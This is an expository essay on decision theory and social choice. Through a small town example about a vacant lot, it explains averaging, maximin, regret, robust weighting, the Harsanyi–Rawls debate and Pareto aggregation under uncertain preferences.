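*Multicriteria decision support in a technology competition for cleaning polluted soil* (Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen, 2000) describes a second Helsinki case. In 1997, the city and Finland's National Technology Agency held a competition to clean the polluted soil of a planned residential area. A board of eight experts defined five criteria for judging the nine proposals. The organisers used a later version of the technique, SMAA-2, to help them choose three finalists for a trial on a small part of the site. These cases show that the technique is practical, but they don't test whether it led to better choices than another method would have.

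### What large numbers can cancel

The council is uncertain about only one resident in the town, but in a city its mistakes about different people may offset each other. Suppose 10,000 residents resemble Carla, and each independently has an even chance of liking parks. A guess of 5 for the park is wrong by 4 points for each resident, but their average will typically be within about 0.04 of 5.

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, turns this into a theorem. The planner sees each person's utility plus a random error. She also doesn't know how one person's units convert into another's, so each person has an unknown conversion factor that averages 1. The errors average zero, and both the errors and the factors are independent across people. If the planner picks the option with the highest observed average, the probability that its true average falls short of the best by more than δ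 is less than q, provided that the population is at least

8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²) / (qδ²).

Here σ_c² and σ_ε² are upper bounds on the variances of the conversion factors and the errors, and M² is an upper bound on people's average squared utility. The proof uses the fact that the variance of an average of independent errors shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of people. In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, and the two variances are 1 and 5. With 600,000 people, the planner can be 99% sure of coming within 0.2 points of the best option.

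That population is enough for two or three options, but Pivato's proof doesn't establish that it is enough for a long list. The proof uses an error bound that holds for an option chosen in advance, but applies it to the winner, which is more likely than other options to owe its position to errors in its favor. A larger population solves this problem. For example, bounding the errors of all the options together shows that three million people are enough for ten options. The main conclusion still holds for any finite list.

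Shared errors are a more serious problem. If every resident underestimates by 2 points how much the traffic from new flats will bother them, the average is off by 2 points whether they live in a village or a city of three million. Pivato cites evidence that people make systematic mistakes about their own happiness, but his assumption that errors average zero excludes mistakes that push everyone in the same direction. A bias that raises every option equally is harmless, and a planner who knows the size of a bias can subtract it. But she can't discover it by collecting more answers of the same kind, and would need different evidence, such as how residents feel about similar flats a few years after they move in.

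Even a weak correlation between people's errors limits how much averaging over more people helps. If the errors of any two of the 10,000 residents have a correlation of just 0.01, the typical error of the average is 0.4 instead of 0.04, about the same as with 100 independent residents. Adding more residents would barely reduce it. In *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, Pivato (2016) surveys earlier work on voting by regions and finds that when voters are not independent, the best voting weights can depend on how strong their preferences are and how those preferences are correlated.

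The conversion factors can also cause errors. Pivato points out that if a person's factor has an expected value other than 1, the planner can correct for this by rescaling that person's utilities. But the planner has to know the expected value. If people who want housing tend to need it badly, and the planner doesn't know how badly, she will give all of their preferences too little weight.

Averaging can also turn a bare ranking into numerical estimates of how strongly people feel. Pearce's observer learns only how people rank the options, and she averages over all the ways people with those rankings might feel. If she respects unanimous preferences and lets nobody dictate, Arrow's theorem implies that she can't always compare Park with Housing by looking only at how people rank those two. Pearce thinks this is sensible, because the position of a third option is a clue to how strongly people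 feel. If Ana puts Mixed between Park and Housing, the gap between those two is probably wider than if she puts Mixed last. Sen was more doubtful, since a small gap may contain several options and a large one may contain none.

In one of Pivato's models, the planner can calculate each option's expected utility from a person's ranking. Each person's utilities are independent draws from one distribution, sorted to match her ranking. With three options and a symmetric distribution, the middle option's utility is on average halfway between the other two. The planner can therefore give 1 point for a first place, 0 for a second and −1 for a third. This is equivalent to the Borda rule, a voting method that awards evenly spaced points by rank. Pivato proves that in a large population, the Borda winner is very likely to have a total utility at or near the maximum. With seven options and a normal distribution,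 the best scores are unevenly spaced, at about 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1.

The model assumes that people with one ranking don't care more than people with another. Pearce gives an example of what can go wrong when this assumption is false. Four kindergarten children prefer x to y because x lets them choose from 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. A fifth child will die of an illness under x but will receive treatment under y. The Borda rule counts every child's ranking equally, so x wins by four to one. According to Pivato, majority voting does pick the option with the highest total if the median gain and the average gain have the same sign for each pair of options. The kindergarten example fails this condition because the median child gains from having one more toy to choose from under x, while the fifth child's death makes the average gain negative.

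### Where the probabilities come from

The acceptability shares above deal with ignorance by treating every possibility as equally likely, so they depend on how one lists the possibilities. They can change even when Carla and the options stay the same. Suppose the council splits green space into trees and play areas, gives each option the same score on both as it had on green space, and makes every combination of the three weights equally likely. Park's share rises from 68.75% to about 90%. If the council splits homes into two criteria instead, Housing's share rises to about 53% and overtakes Park's.

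An argument the economist Abba Lerner made in 1944 has the same weakness. He argued that a planner who knows nothing about people's individual utility functions should divide wealth equally. If an extra pound is worth less to people the more they have, equal division gives the highest expected total utility. Pivato notes that "total ignorance" is too vague to support this, and that the argument needs quite specific assumptions about the probability distribution.

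The council may not need to know p exactly, though. If it is confident that p is at least 0.4, Park wins on the original scale whether p is 0.4 or 0.9. *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to Hannah, a shopper who wavers between two jackets. Jacket A is worth 0.9 to her in one mood and 0.4 in the other, and jacket B is worth 0.5 in both. If her past choices show that the first mood is at least as likely as the second, A is worth at least 0.65 on average, so she should buy it. When the range of probabilities is too wide to settle the choice, Hu and colleagues judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range.

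Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, describes a planner who doesn't use probabilities. The planner keeps several possible totals and calls one option better than another only if it scores higher on all of them. This can work well for dividing goods. The best way to share clinic hours between Ana and Ben may be the same however each of them weighs clinic hours against parking spaces. Mandler proves that there is exactly one best division when the benefit of each group of goods doesn't depend on the others and every extra unit adds less than the one before. But for the vacant lot, the totals in the town's two profiles rank every pair of options differently, so Mandler's planner could not rank any of them.

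### Compromises that are never best

An acceptability of zero may seem a poor reason to reject Mixed, because compromises are often everybody's second choice and counting first places ignores how close they come. Suppose a better design raised Mixed's total to 18.5 in both profiles. It would still lose to Park by 22 to 18.5 if Carla likes parks, and to Housing by 19 to 18.5 if she likes housing. But at p = 1/2 Mixed would have the highest expected total, with 18.5 against 18 for Park and 15 for Housing. So an option that isn't the best under either of Carla's possible tastes can still be the best choice for a council that doesn't know her taste.

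If the analysis includes every weight between the two extremes, an option that is not best under any of them can't have the highest expected total. An option's expected total is its total at the average weight, and the average weight is one of those included.

*Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) offers a less strict test, which also counts how often an option is close to the best. If the council counts a shortfall of up to 2 points as close, the original version of Mixed passes for 12.5% of the weights on green space. The same approach lets the welfare weights vary, either freely or with each person's weight kept below half the total.

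No set of welfare weights makes the original Mixed the best option. A lottery with a 61% chance of Park and a 39% chance of Housing gives everyone a higher expected utility than Mixed does. Ana gets 6.1 instead of 6, and Ben gets 5.73 instead of 5. Carla gets 5.88 if she likes parks and 4.12 if she likes housing, instead of 4 in either case. The lottery therefore has a higher weighted total than Mixed, whatever the weights. Since the lottery's total is an average of Park's and Housing's, at least one of those two must also have a higher total than Mixed.

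This is a good reason for a council that maximizes expected totals to drop Mixed, but it is less convincing to a council that cares how people fare after the draw. Mixed gives every resident at least 4. All three prefer the lottery beforehand, but it leaves Ana with 0 if Housing is drawn, and Ben with 3 and possibly Carla with 1 if Park is drawn.

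## Choosing for the worst case

A council that has no basis for estimating the probability of what Carla wants can guard against being wrong about her by using maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is best. Mixed does well by this standard because its total is 15 whatever Carla wants, although it never has the highest expected total.

### Which worst case

The council finds an option's lowest possible total by adding up the utilities in each profile and taking the smaller sum. The lowest individual result is the smallest utility that any resident might have for that option.

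| | Park | Mixed | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible total | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Worst-off person if Carla likes parks | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Worst-off person if Carla likes housing | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Worst-off person under either taste | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Mixed wins in every row, but for different reasons. A council that looks at the lowest total is cautious only about what it doesn't know, and would go back to plain addition if Carla answered the survey. If it looked at the worst-off person instead, it would keep doing so even if it knew everything. The two rules can easily lead to different choices. If a cheaper design cut Ben's utility for Mixed from 5 to 3.5, Mixed's total would fall to 13.5 and Park would have the best lowest total, while Mixed would still be best for the worst-off person.

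*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) names two operations. Scalarisation turns several objectives into one score, and robustification assigns a cautious value to a set of possible results. The council can scalarise the residents' interests by adding up their utilities or by taking the lowest one. With either method, it can apply the same caution about Carla, or none.

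For example, it could find the worst-off person's utility in each profile and then average over the profiles. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses this measure for elections in which every utility is an independent draw from one continuous distribution. The paper finds that, among voting rules that award points by rank, only the veto rule, which elects the option with the fewest last places, is asymptotically optimal for the worst-off voter. Nobody in the town ranks Mixed last, so Mixed wins under the veto rule too.

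When people's preferences vary separately, the lowest possible total is the sum of each person's lowest utility:

min over profiles of [u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)] = min u₁(x) + … + min uₙ(x).

The two sides are equal. The left can't be smaller than the right, because nobody can fall below her own minimum, and it can't be larger, because one possible profile puts everyone at her minimum at once. So Park scores 10 + 3 + 1, and Housing scores 0 + 10 + 1.

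These sums score Park using Carla's housing-loving row and Housing using her park-loving row. The council in effect gives her the row 1, 4, 1, which she has already ruled out by preferring the coin toss to Mixed.

The council might also be unsure how much each resident should count. If the welfare weights can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, the lowest possible weighted total equals the lowest individual utility, because the least favourable weights put everything on the worst-off resident. A council that is completely unsure about the weights and chooses for the worst case will therefore follow maximin over people.

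Partial doubt about the weights gives a result in between. If no resident's weight may exceed 1/2, the lowest weighted total is the average of the two lowest utilities, which is 4.5 for Mixed and, under Carla's less favourable taste, 2 for Park and 0.5 for Housing. A cap of 1/3 forces equal weights, so the result is again the lowest possible total, divided by three. The operations researcher Włodzimierz Ogryczak shows how to use a linear program (a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints) to compute such worst-case averages under imprecise weights.

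### Regret

Minimax regret is a different kind of caution. For each profile, the council works out how far an option's total falls short of the best total available. It then chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest:

| Shortfall in total utility | Park | Mixed | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Carla likes parks | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| If Carla likes housing | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest | 5 | 7 | 11 |

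Park wins because it never falls more than 5 points short of the best option. Mixed is safe in absolute terms, but it falls 7 points short if Carla turns out to like parks. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* (Weber, 2025) credits the idea to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951, building on Abraham Wald's maximin approach of 1945.

The verdict depends on how the utilities are scaled. When everyone's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Mixed wins because its largest shortfall is 0.74, compared with 1 for both Park and Housing. Mixed also has the highest lowest total on that scale, at 1.26 compared with 1 for each of the others, and it was already the winner by that measure.

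One clear advantage of using regret is that the choice can depend on evidence that would not affect a maximin choice. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a planner who knows how well people fare now and learns what share of them vote for a new policy. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and everybody votes for the policy that is better for them. Nobody observes how much better or worse the new policy would be.

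Suppose everyone has a utility of 0.4 now and 45% vote for the change. At worst, the supporters gain almost nothing and the opponents drop to nearly 0, for an average of 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18. At best, the supporters rise to 1 and the opponents lose almost nothing, for an average of 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67. A maximin planner compares 0.18 with 0.4 and keeps the status quo. She would keep it even if 99% voted for the change, because the worst average would then be 0.396.

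For a planner who minimizes regret, keeping the status quo could forgo 0.67 − 0.4 = 0.27, while changing could lose 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22. So she makes the change, although a majority voted against it. In general, with a vote share v and a status quo utility s, keeping the status quo can cost up to v(1 − s) and changing can cost up to (1 − v)s. The first is larger exactly when

v > s.

Manski shows that the same threshold holds when people's current utilities differ, with their average in place of s. A planner who expects the result to lie midway between the two bounds also uses this threshold. The rule makes sense because people who are already well off have little to gain and much to lose, but Manski knows of no existing voting procedure that raises the threshold as current welfare rises. Such a procedure would first require measuring current welfare on the common scale.

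### What a coin toss can guarantee

The impossible Carla with the row 1, 4, 1 no longer affects the choice once the council may toss a coin. Suppose the council builds the park with probability q and housing otherwise. The expected total is then 11 + 11q if Carla likes parks and 19 − 5q if she likes housing. The first total rises with q and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/2. A fair coin gives an expected total of 16.5 whichever she likes, compared with 15 for Mixed.

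The figure 16.5 has already appeared, as the expected total at which Park and Housing tie when the probability that Carla likes parks is 5/16. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 explains the coincidence. Imagine an opponent who picks that probability in order to hold the council to the lowest possible expected total. If p is the probability she picks, the council's best option gives the largest of 14 + 8p, 15 and 19 − 8p, which is smallest at p = 5/16. The theorem states that, with finitely many options and profiles,

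max over lotteries, min over profiles = min over probabilities, max over options.

So 5/16 is the least favourable probability, and a council that adopts the toss acts as if it believed in it. Without lotteries the two sides come apart, because the best guarantee is then 15. (The same method works for regret. Building the park with probability 11/16 keeps the expected shortfall down to about 3.4 points in either profile, compared with 5 for Park on its own.)

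Before the coin is tossed, the toss is also better than Mixed for the worst-off person, whose expected utility is 5 rather than 4. But if the coin lands on Housing, Ana still gets 0, and the total is only 11 if Carla likes parks. Suppose the council instead finds the worst-off person's utility for each result of the toss and averages the two. The toss then scores 1.5 if Carla likes parks and 0.5 if she likes housing, while Mixed scores 4.

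The council can defend either approach. Carla's taste doesn't depend on the coin, which is a reason to average over the coin before looking for the worst taste. A council that allocates many lots could also expect good and bad flips to balance out. With one lot, 16.5 is guaranteed only as an average over the coin flip, which may not reassure residents much when they have to live beside the actual result.

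### Computing a cautious choice

Armbruster and Delage developed maximin over possible preferences into a general optimization method in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. They consider someone who chooses a decision z, such as how to divide her savings, before a chance event ξ determines the outcome h(z, ξ). Her utility function is known only to belong to a set U, and the method solves

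max over z, min over u in U, of E[u(h(z, ξ))].

The set contains every function that fits her answers to questions about lotteries and has a suitable general shape. If she is averse to risk, for example, each extra pound must add less utility than the one before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Fabio Maccheroni, who worked out when a cautious person's choices fit this pattern.

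The problem is difficult because it has a minimum inside a maximum and U usually contains infinitely many functions. Armbruster and Delage show that, under mild conditions, it reduces to one linear program. The town example is small enough to show how.

Suppose that Carla has told the council only that she prefers the coin toss to Mixed. With Mixed fixed at 4, her utilities for Park and Housing, s and t, can be any numbers from 0 to 10 whose sum is at least 8. Let the council build Park, Mixed and Housing with probabilities q_P, q_M and q_H. Carla's lowest expected utility is 4q_M plus the value of

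minimize q_P s + q_H t, subject to s + t ≥ 8, s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0.

(The upper limit of 10 never matters, because the minimum makes s and t sum to exactly 8.) Every linear minimization has a matching maximization with the same value, called its dual. Here it is

maximize 8y, subject to y ≤ q_P, y ≤ q_H, y ≥ 0.

The dual has a plain interpretation. Carla's answer means that a coin toss is worth at least 4 to her. The council's lottery contains such a toss with probability 2y, and this part contributes at least 8y. Now both steps are maximizations, so the council can take them together. Adding Ana's and Ben's utilities gives

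maximize 13q_P + 15q_M + 10q_H + 8y,

subject to y ≤ q_P, y ≤ q_H and q_P + q_M + q_H = 1, with no negative variables. The solution is the even coin toss, with a guaranteed expected total of 15.5. Mixed guarantees 15, Park 13 and Housing 10. More answers from Carla would add more dual variables, but the program would remain linear.

The problem of scale also affects worst cases over utility functions. Multiplying Carla's original park-loving row by ten changes the town's lowest totals to 14, 15 and 19, so Housing wins instead of Mixed. Armbruster and Delage offer a version that uses certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds as good as the lottery, and it stays the same when her utility function changes units. This works well for one investor whose outcomes are sums of money, but a pound may still be worth different amounts to Ana and Ben.

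Wu and colleagues extend the method to outcomes with several attributes, such as green space and homes, and test it numerically. They assume that more of an attribute is never worse. They also assume a form of caution in which a person would rather have a coin toss between "much green space, few homes" and "little green space, many homes" than one between much of both and little of both.

The method makes the problem finite by laying a grid over the possible pairs, cutting each cell into two triangles, and treating utility as linear on each triangle. One scheme finds the worst utility function with a linear program and searches for the best decision separately. A second scheme uses yes-or-no variables to record which triangle an outcome falls in, and finds both the worst utility function and the best decision with one larger program.

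The two schemes produced the same worst-case functions and optimal values, but the first was much faster because the number of yes-or-no variables in the second grows quickly with the number of chance scenarios. The second also worked with three attributes, but slowly. Small changes to the answers had little effect on the results. These tests covered only the computation, so they don't establish whether a person would be happier with a maximin choice than with one based on a good estimate of her utility function.

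### Doubtful weights

Sometimes the group agrees on how the options score but disagrees about which criteria matter. Hu and Mehrotra (2012) developed the "multiexpert multicriteria robust weighted sum" model for this case in *Robust and Stochastically Weighted Multiobjective Optimization Models and Reformulations*. The model collects the plausible weights into a region and finds the decision whose worst weighted sum over that region is best. They illustrate a version that includes random quantities with examples from disaster planning and farm revenue. Mehrotra and Kim (2011) apply robust weights to state budgets in *Outcome based state budget allocation for diabetes prevention programs using multi-criteria optimization*.

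Suppose the council keeps its earlier scores for green space and homes and asks two planners for weights. One puts 0.7 on green space and 0.3 on homes, and the other puts 0.4 on green space and 0.6 on homes. Park's weighted sums are 6.6 and 4.2, Mixed's are both 4, and Housing's are 3.4 and 5.8. Park wins because its worst sum, 4.2, is higher than Mixed's 4 and Housing's 3.4.

A third planner with a weight of 0.5 doesn't change the result, and neither would fifty more, because a linear function takes its lowest value at an end of the range. But one planner with a weight of 0.2 lowers Park's worst sum to 2.6, and Mixed wins. In this model, extreme views have the most influence, regardless of how many people share them. That may suit a panel that wants to respect every expert's objection, but it is a strange way to treat residents. A chooser who wants the number of people holding a view to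 matter should combine the experts within each profile first.

Wang (2024) applies worst-case reasoning to the experts' utility functions as well, in a two-stage method for panels that give only rankings. The first stage finds the least favourable utility functions for every expert and attribute.

Weber starts from no knowledge of the weights at all and measures performance as a ratio. If fᵢ(x) is option x's score on criterion i, and fᵢ* is the best score any option achieves on it, then the worst ratio of x's weighted sum to the best achievable weighted sum, over all possible weights, is

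ρ(x) = min over i of fᵢ(x) / fᵢ*.

For any weights, no option's weighted sum can exceed the weighted sum of the best scores, because no option beats the best score on any criterion. The ratio of option x's weighted sum to the best option's is therefore at least a weighted average of x's ratios on the individual criteria, which can't be below the smallest of them. Putting all the weight on the criterion where x's ratio is smallest gives exactly that ratio.

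The council can treat each resident as a criterion. Mixed gives Ana 6/10 of her best, Ben 5/10 and Carla 4/9, so it guarantees at least 44% of the best weighted total, whatever the residents' weights. Park guarantees 30% if Carla likes parks and 11% if she likes housing, and Housing guarantees 0%.

Weber prefers ratios to differences because changing the units does not affect them. But ratios depend on where zero is. Adding 10 points to every utility in the town's table doesn't change anyone's preferences or the differences between options, yet it raises Mixed's guarantee from 44% to 74%. A ratio is informative only if zero means something definite, such as no profit or no service.

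### Too much caution

The usual complaint about maximin is that one far-fetched possibility can decide the choice. The most direct remedy is to learn more. If Carla says whether she prefers Park or Housing, the guaranteed total rises from 15 to either 22 or 19, depending on her answer, and caution about her preferences no longer lowers it.

When many people's preferences are uncertain, it also helps to rule out the case where all those preferences are at their worst values at once. Suppose a hundred residents like Carla each get 9 or 1 from a park and 4 from Mixed. With separate utility sets, the park's lowest total is 100, which occurs if all hundred dislike parks, and Mixed wins with 400. In 2004, Bertsimas and Sim proposed an uncertainty budget, which allows only some of the unknown quantities to take their worst values. If at most 62 residents can dislike the park, its lowest total is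 38 × 9 + 62 × 1 = 404, and it beats Mixed.

That is a generous allowance. If each resident independently had an even chance of liking parks, there would be less than a 1% chance that more than 62 would dislike them. If a common cause shapes their tastes, such as a shortage of flats that affects everyone, the budget has to be larger. A budget of 63 is enough to bring Mixed back.

Other methods keep the whole set but give less influence to possibilities far from a best guess. Zhang and colleagues use the analytic centre of the remaining polyhedron as the guess and let the chooser decide how much weight to give deviations from it. Unlike earlier schemes, which allowed equal deviations in both directions, theirs allows larger deviations on one side, which suits a set whose centre lies close to one edge. In a portfolio problem, they report that the method strikes a balance between protecting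 against the worst case and being too cautious.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best totals. With weight a on the worst total and 1 − a on the best, Park scores 22 − 8a, Mixed 15 and Housing 19 − 8a. Park wins unless a exceeds 7/8, so even a fairly pessimistic council would choose it over Mixed. The formula can rely on incompatible assumptions, since Park's best total assumes that Carla likes parks and Housing's assumes that she likes flats. It also ignores every total between the best and the worst, which matters far more with two thousand profiles than with two.

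If the council is willing to use probabilities after all, it can average over the worst fraction of cases. Suppose that Carla's tastes are equally likely and the council looks at the worst 60% of the probability. For Park this consists of the 50% in which the total is 14, plus another 10% in which it is 22, and the average is

(0.5 × 14 + 0.1 × 22) / 0.6 ≈ 15.3.

Mixed scores 15 and Housing 12.3, so Park narrowly wins. Mixed wins with any fraction below 4/7. Lowering the fraction makes the choice more cautious, moving from the expected total at 100% down to the worst case, but the right fraction can't be determined mathematically.

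### Harsanyi against Rawls

The case for maximin as a principle of justice comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) briefly describes him as giving priority to the welfare of the worst off. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would turn out to be. He argued that they would arrange inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. He measured advantage by goods such as income and opportunities rather than by utility.

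Rawls thought maximin was a reasonable rule when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, she cares little about gains above the minimum she can secure, and the alternatives have outcomes she could hardly accept. He thought that choosing the rules of a whole society, once and for all, met these conditions, but he did not claim that maximin is a good rule for every risk.

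Harsanyi replied in 1975, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He describes someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, they must take the New York job, however small the risk of a crash. Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should instead assume they have an equal chance of being anyone, and so choose the society with the highest average utility.

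His other examples concern priority between people. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully if treated. The second also has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer if treated. Giving priority to the worst off means treating the second patient.

Rawls had already said in a 1974 paper that his criterion was for large social institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi found it hard to believe that basic moral principles could change with the number of people involved.

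The flight example is an objection to applying maximin to possible outcomes, while the patients example is an objection to applying it to people. Only the first objection applies to a council that adds up utilities and judges each option by its lowest possible total. The council has a partial defence, because the traveller knows that crashes are very rare, while the council may know nothing about Carla. Harsanyi would have the council treat her two possible tastes as equally likely. But equal probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed, so the council would have to choose a list, and that choice is hard to justify.

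The decision about the vacant lot does not fit Rawls's conditions very well either. Ana's 0 for Housing means she likes it least, but she could surely live with it. The case for protecting the worst-off person would be much stronger if the council were deciding whether to close the only clinic some residents can reach.

Maximin over people also has a simpler defect, which leximin repairs. Suppose a new design for Mixed raised Ana to 9 and Ben to 8 but left Carla at 4. Maximin ranks the two designs equally because the worst-off person still has 4, although two residents gain and nobody loses. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. It ranks the new design higher because the second-worst-off person has 8 instead of 5.

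Weber repairs his ratios differently, by adding a small share of the average ratio to the smallest one. Unlike leximin, this lets a large enough gain for others outweigh a tiny loss to the worst off, which many people would consider an advantage.

A council undecided between Harsanyi and Rawls can also use Weber's method to find a compromise between them. One of his examples has two criteria, the utility of the worst-off person and the average utility. If Carla likes parks, Park achieves 75% of the best possible score on its weaker criterion, and Mixed achieves 68% on its own. If she likes housing, Park achieves 25% and Mixed achieves 79%. Housing scores zero in both cases because of Ana. So Park is the better compromise if the council knows that Carla likes parks, and Mixed is better if it doesn't know which she likes.

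### Menus and exaggerated answers

Adding an option can change which of the existing options minimax regret selects, even if the new option isn't selected itself. Suppose a developer proposes a tower with a roof garden. Ana gives it 2, Ben gives it 10, and Carla gives it 0 if she likes parks and 10 if she likes housing, so its total is 12 or 22. The best total when Carla likes housing rises from 19 to 22, which raises Park's largest shortfall from 5 to 8. The largest shortfall is still 7 for Mixed and 11 for Housing, and it is 10 for the tower. Mixed now has the smallest, so the council builds it instead of Park.

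A defender of regret can answer that the tower increases what the town could miss out on. Before the proposal, building a park in a town that wanted housing would have given up 5 points, and now it would give up 8. This reply is fair when the tower is a real option, but less convincing when a rival of the park can propose a tower with no intention of building it. A council that uses regret should therefore probably fix its list of serious options before it collects any utilities. Adding the tower doesn't change the maximin scores of the original three options.

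People can also manipulate worst-case rules by misreporting what they want. If Ana reports a utility of 0 for Mixed instead of her true 6, Mixed's lowest total drops from 15 to 9 and its lowest individual utility from 4 to 0. Park, which Ana prefers, then wins under both maximin rules, with a lowest total of 14 and a lowest individual utility of 1.

This lie would gain her nothing if the council maximized the expected total, because Mixed never wins under that rule. But other lies would work. If the council thinks there is a 40% chance that Carla likes parks, Ben can change the winner from Park to Housing by reporting 0 for Park instead of 3. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that someone can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that doesn't use chance, has three or more possible winners, and has no dictator.

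Rescaling limits how far anyone can exaggerate, but not always enough to stop a false report from changing the outcome. When utilities run from 0 to 1, Ana's false report leaves Mixed with a lowest total of 0.66, while Park and Housing tie at 1. The compromise loses, and her favorite option only ties for first.

Exaggeration can also backfire when others respond. On the original scale, if Ben answers Ana's lie by reporting 0 for Park, the lowest totals become 11 for Park, 9 for Mixed and 11 for Housing. If the council breaks the tie by flipping a coin, Ana's expected utility is 5, less than the 6 she would have got from Mixed if both had told the truth.

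## What agreement among stakeholders requires when preferences are incomplete

Averages and worst-case rules both give the council an answer, but a resident could dispute the assumptions behind them, such as the probability assigned to Carla's taste or the degree of caution. The Pareto principle is harder to dispute. If Ana, Ben and Carla all find one option at least as good as another, the council has no obvious reason to overrule them. When everyone has a single known utility function, this principle and the axioms of expected utility lead to Harsanyi's weighted sum. When people have utility sets, the principle allows many weighted sums, and the council can choose among them. Attempts to narrow that choice soon lead to conflicts between axioms that each look harmless alone.

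### One function from each person

Ana and Ben rank every pair of the three options in opposite ways, so the residents can agree only about lotteries. Suppose the council builds Park with probability q and Housing otherwise. Ana finds this lottery at least as good as Mixed if q is at least 3/5, and Ben does if q is at most 5/7. A park-loving Carla agrees if q is at least 3/8, and a housing-loving Carla agrees if q is at most 5/8. All four conditions hold when q is between 3/5 and 5/8. Under the Pareto principle, the council must then rank the lottery at least as high as Mixed.

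Danan and colleagues proved in 2015 what the principle implies in general. They represent each person's preferences, and society's too, by a convex utility set. If the Pareto principle holds, every social utility function has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where uᵢ is one function from person i's set, the weights θᵢ are non-negative, and γ is a constant. Conversely, if all of society's functions have this form, the principle holds.

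The proof is geometric. The functions that can be built by adding together non-negative multiples of people's possible functions and a constant form a convex cone. If society used a function u₀ outside this cone, a flat surface would separate u₀ from the cone. The direction perpendicular to that surface corresponds to a pair of lotteries, p and q, where p is at least as good as q under every function that anyone might have, but worse under u₀. This would violate the Pareto principle, so u₀ must lie in the cone.

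A function in the cone might use several functions from the same person, but one is always enough. For example, twice Carla's park-loving row plus once her housing-loving row is 19, 12 and 11. This is three times the mixture that puts two-thirds of the weight on the first row, and her convex set contains that mixture. (The argument also needs the cone to include its own boundary. It does whenever each person's set consists of finitely many functions and their mixtures, as Carla's does. Otherwise, some social functions may only be limits of such sums.)

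A weaker principle requires only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is. Danan and colleagues show that it permits negative weights, and even two functions for the same person, one counted for her and one against her. The council could then add Carla's park-loving row and subtract her housing-loving row. That is a strange way to treat someone torn between the two, which is a good reason to require the full principle.

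Even the full principle leaves the council a lot of freedom. With equal weights, the possible social functions give Park a total of 14 + 8t, Mixed 15 and Housing 19 − 8t, where t runs from 0 if Carla loves housing to 1 if she loves parks. The council may keep all, some or just one of these functions. If it keeps only t = 0, it has a complete ranking and builds the flats, even if Carla can't decide. It may also link the weights to the tastes, for example by counting Carla three times if she loves parks and once if she loves housing. Danan and colleagues give an example in which nobody can separate society's weights from its choice of functions. They leave open which further conditions would separate the two while still letting society choose among people's functions.

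Survey answers are never exact, so a council may satisfy the Pareto conditions only approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that this matters little when each person has one utility function. If the group's function departs from the Pareto conditions by at most a fixed tolerance, it lies within half that tolerance of a weighted sum of the individuals' functions.

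### Agreement that an option is not at least as good

Now suppose that all three residents are undecided between Carla's two rows. None of them can rank Park against Housing, so the Pareto principle doesn't constrain how the council ranks that pair. The council may therefore drop the row where Housing is better, keep the one where Park is better, and call Park better. This wouldn't violate the principle, even though the council would have discarded a taste that everyone found plausible.

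The economists Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura rule this out in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* with a dual principle called Pareto*. If nobody finds one lottery at least as good as another, society must not either. In the example, nobody finds Park at least as good as Housing, because each resident has a row in which Park is worse. Nobody finds Housing at least as good as Park either. So the council has to leave the pair unranked, as the residents do.

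The resulting theorem mirrors the one from 2015. Under the Pareto principle, every social function must come from some combination of individual functions, one from each person. Under Pareto*, every such combination must produce some social function. The theorem requires one pair of outcomes that everybody ranks in the same strict order under every possible taste. (The town's three options include no such pair. Leaving the lot as a rubbish tip that everyone rates at 0 would provide one, since everyone gives Mixed at least 4.)

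Half of the theorem is easy to check. Suppose that every combination has a corresponding social function, and that nobody finds p at least as good as q. Then each person has at least one function that ranks q strictly higher. Some social function is a weighted sum of such functions, one from each person, so it ranks q higher too, and society does not find p at least as good as q. The proof of the other half again uses a separating surface.

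If everyone finds a particular utility function plausible, society must keep it, though possibly rescaled. If everyone has the same utility set, the two principles together require society to adopt that set. The 2015 theorem does not guarantee either result.

This protection is weak, because a council that always follows Ana still satisfies both principles. The weights only have to be non-negative and not all zero, and every combination includes Ana's function, so her function alone counts as a weighted sum for each one. Carla's two tastes then appear only with zero weight.

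If the council insists on equal weights, Pareto* requires it to keep every value of t from 0 to 1, so the council can't rank any two of Park, Mixed and Housing. Leaving them unranked seems fair if Carla is torn, but less so if she has a preference the council could learn by asking her. In either case, the council still has to choose what to build.

### Danan's impossibility theorem

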